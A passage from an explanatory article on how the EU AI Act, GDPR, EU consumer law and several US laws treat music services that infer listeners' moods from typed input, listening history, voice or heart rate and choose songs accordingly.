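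A service that infers emotions from voices therefore doesn't yet have to meet the high-risk requirements, which include risk management, standards for training data and human oversight. But since 2 August 2026, organisations that use an AI system have had to tell people when they are exposed to emotion recognition, as the European Commission explains. The Commission's guidelines on this duty aren't binding, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*.

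Under this duty, Tom's service would have to tell him that an emotion recognition system is operating, at the latest when he is first exposed to it. The Act doesn't clearly require the service to tell him each evening that it detected sadness and chose cheerful songs for that reason. It also doesn't require the service to ask what mood he wants.

People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers. If Theodor, the father in the story about Alexa, ran emotion recognition software on his daughter's voice at home, the Act wouldn't require him to tell her. The company that supplied the software would still have a supplier's duties. If the company ran the analysis itself as part of a music service, it would probably count as a deployer too.

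### Workplaces and schools

The Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions unless it is for medical or safety reasons. According to Freshfields, the ban mainly aims to protect people from intrusion and discrimination in relationships where they have less power. It would cover the call centre that plays energetic music to workers who sound frustrated.

The ban is narrower than its wording suggests. CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II* lists several exclusions, including software that infers emotions from written text and call centres that track their customers' emotions by voice. The same call centre could therefore scan its workers' chat messages for frustrated wording and play them the same music without breaking the ban. Employment and data protection law would still apply and might forbid it.

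### Manipulation that causes significant harm

A separate ban on manipulation applies whatever signal a system uses. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
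4. The result is, or is reasonably likely to be, significant harm.

Music can meet the second condition. The Commission's example of a manipulative technique is background audio that alters people's moods, for instance by making them more anxious. A technique can count as manipulative even if people know about it, provided they can't control or resist its effect. Nobody has to intend the manipulation, since a system may learn it in training. On these points the law is closer to Klenk's account of manipulation than to the view that manipulation must be hidden.

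The last two conditions exclude most mood regulation from the ban. Tom felt better after an hour of cheerful songs, but they may not have affected any decision he made. A service that kept him up until two every night for months would be closer to prohibited, because the Commission gives more weight to lasting and cumulative harm than to brief effects.

Even then, it might be hard to show that the service caused the harm. The Commission accepts that a supplier may be unable to foresee depression caused by life events it doesn't know about. If Ines got worse after her marriage ended, the company behind her app could blame the breakup. That excuse would be weaker if the company had stored her low marks for six weeks and kept recommending whatever made her listen longest.

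A related ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Like the first ban, it applies only where there is significant harm, but it doesn't require that the person's ability to make an informed decision be impaired. It could protect a fourteen-year-old or a person with dementia. Loneliness doesn't qualify, because anyone may experience it, though exploiting it could still break the first ban.

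Companies that break these bans face fines of up to €35 million or, if their worldwide annual turnover exceeds €500 million, up to 7% of that turnover. Partly because the fines are so high, the Commission wants the bans interpreted narrowly.

### Three routes to the same playlist

Suppose three services each play a listener the same five songs to calm her down. She typed "tense" into the first. The second inferred her mood from her listening history, and the third from her voice or heart rate.

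| | Typed mood | Listening history | Voice or heart rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion recognition under the Act | No | Probably not | Yes |
| Duty to disclose emotion recognition | No | Probably not | Yes, since August 2026 |
| High-risk duties | No | Probably not | Yes, from December 2027 |
| Ban at work and school | No | Probably not | Yes, with exceptions |
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Possible | Possible | Possible |
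| Data protection law | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The songs and their effect on her could be identical in all three cases. The Commission's draft treats the way someone types as biometric, but not the content of what they type. The first service would therefore move into the third column if it inferred tension from how fast she typed. The second could move there if it analysed the rhythm of her taps on the skip button, since click patterns are on the Commission's list. A record of which songs she skipped is probably not biometric, because it describes her choices rather than her movements.

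Speech can also fall on either side. A smart speaker that converts a request into text and uses only the words is probably in the same position as the first service, while one that analyses pitch is in the third column. The Act may therefore regulate tone more strictly than words, although words revealed much more about people's feelings in Koch and colleagues' study.

Treating the typed mood more leniently makes sense because the listener chose to disclose it. That reason doesn't apply to listening history, because the second listener told the service nothing about her mood and may not know that it made a guess. She is in much the same position as Tom. If the aim is to protect people from hidden mood inference, this is the largest gap in the emotion recognition rules.

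### The Alexa paper and the final text

Atabey and colleagues objected in 2023 that, under the draft Act, Alexa's combination of emotion recognition and music could count as limited-risk, high-risk or prohibited, depending on how one described its effects. The draft listed emotion recognition as high-risk when police or border agencies used it, but put only light duties on its use in games. They thought this overlooked how strongly music can affect decisions and health. They also objected that the ban on manipulation covered physical and psychological harm but not financial harm.

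The final text addresses part of this criticism. It lists emotion recognition as high-risk in every sector, so a speaker that analyses its owner's voice to choose music is no longer exempt as an entertainment product. The ban on manipulation now refers to "significant harm", which the European Commission takes to include financial loss.

Their broader objection still stands. The same speaker would be high-risk in ordinary use but prohibited if its music led someone into a ruinous purchase, and the company may not know in advance which will happen. They also concluded that no use of emotional AI is inherently safe, whereas the Act sorts systems by level of risk.

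Consumer law covers some of what the Act doesn't. The EU's directive on unfair commercial practices applies to practices likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. It doesn't require significant harm. In 2021 guidance, the Commission counted continued use of a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as such a decision. A regulator could therefore examine a service that uses sad listeners' moods to keep them listening, whichever signal the service relies on. The regulator would still have to show that the practice was unfair, misleading or aggressive.

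The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which it scheduled in its work programme for proposal in the last quarter of 2026. In a 2025 public consultation, it asked about addictive design and personalisation that exploits people's vulnerabilities. A law on those subjects could apply to all three playlists, but it would not be binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopted it.

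### When a mood becomes health data

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that a system the AI Act permits may still be unlawful under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR covers all three services if their records relate to an identifiable person. Each service then needs a legal basis for using the data and must tell listeners what it uses the data for. If that basis is consent, listeners must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, and the service must then stop any use of the data that relied on it. Listeners can also refuse to let a company use their data for direct marketing, including profiling them by mood for that purpose.

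The rules are stricter for health data, which the GDPR defines as data related to physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. A company generally needs explicit consent or one of a few other specific grounds to use them. Marking "sad" once probably doesn't reveal anyone's health status, since healthy people are often sad. Six weeks of low mood ratings might, particularly if the app uses them to estimate the risk of depression.

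The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these categories broadly. In 2022 it held that data can be sensitive even if they reveal sensitive information only indirectly. In 2024 it held that orders for pharmacy medicines are health data even when it is only probable that the customer will take them. By the same reasoning, a listening history could become health data once a service uses it to infer that someone is depressed. The court hasn't ruled on playlists, and a service that infers only that someone likes quiet music at night would have a strong argument that it holds no health data.

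The GDPR gives less protection against the choice of songs itself. It restricts fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but Atabey and colleagues observe that choosing a song doesn't appear to have such effects.

### The United States

The United States has no general federal law on emotion recognition, so a listener's protection depends on where she lives, what the company measures and what it promises. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting voiceprints or scans of face geometry, and lets people sue over violations. A company that measures pitch could argue that it never makes a voiceprint, and the law doesn't list heart rate. In 2024 Colorado and California extended their privacy protections for sensitive data to neural data, which matters for headsets that use brain activity to choose music but not for ordinary playlists.

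Washington State's My Health My Data Act of 2023 comes closer to covering the second playlist. It protects information about mental health that a company infers, including by machine learning, from data unrelated to health. It could therefore cover an inference from listening history that someone is depressed, but probably not an inference that they want calm music.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 it accused the online counselling company BetterHelp of sharing users' mental-health information with advertisers after promising to keep it private, and BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. A music service that broke a similar promise about mood data would face the same risk. The FTC would find it harder to pursue a service for deception if its terms disclosed that it shared the data.

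Whether the Food and Drug Administration regulates a music app as a medical device depends partly on what the company claims the app does. In the 2019 edition of its guidance on wellness products, the agency gave the example of an app that plays music to help people relax and manage stress, which it considers low-risk and doesn't intend to regulate as a medical device. If a company claims that an app playing the same songs treats an anxiety disorder, it is making a medical claim and may have to show that the app is safe and effective. EU law makes a similar distinction, and the European Commission notes that a system that infers emotions for diagnosis or treatment may have to meet the rules for medical devices.
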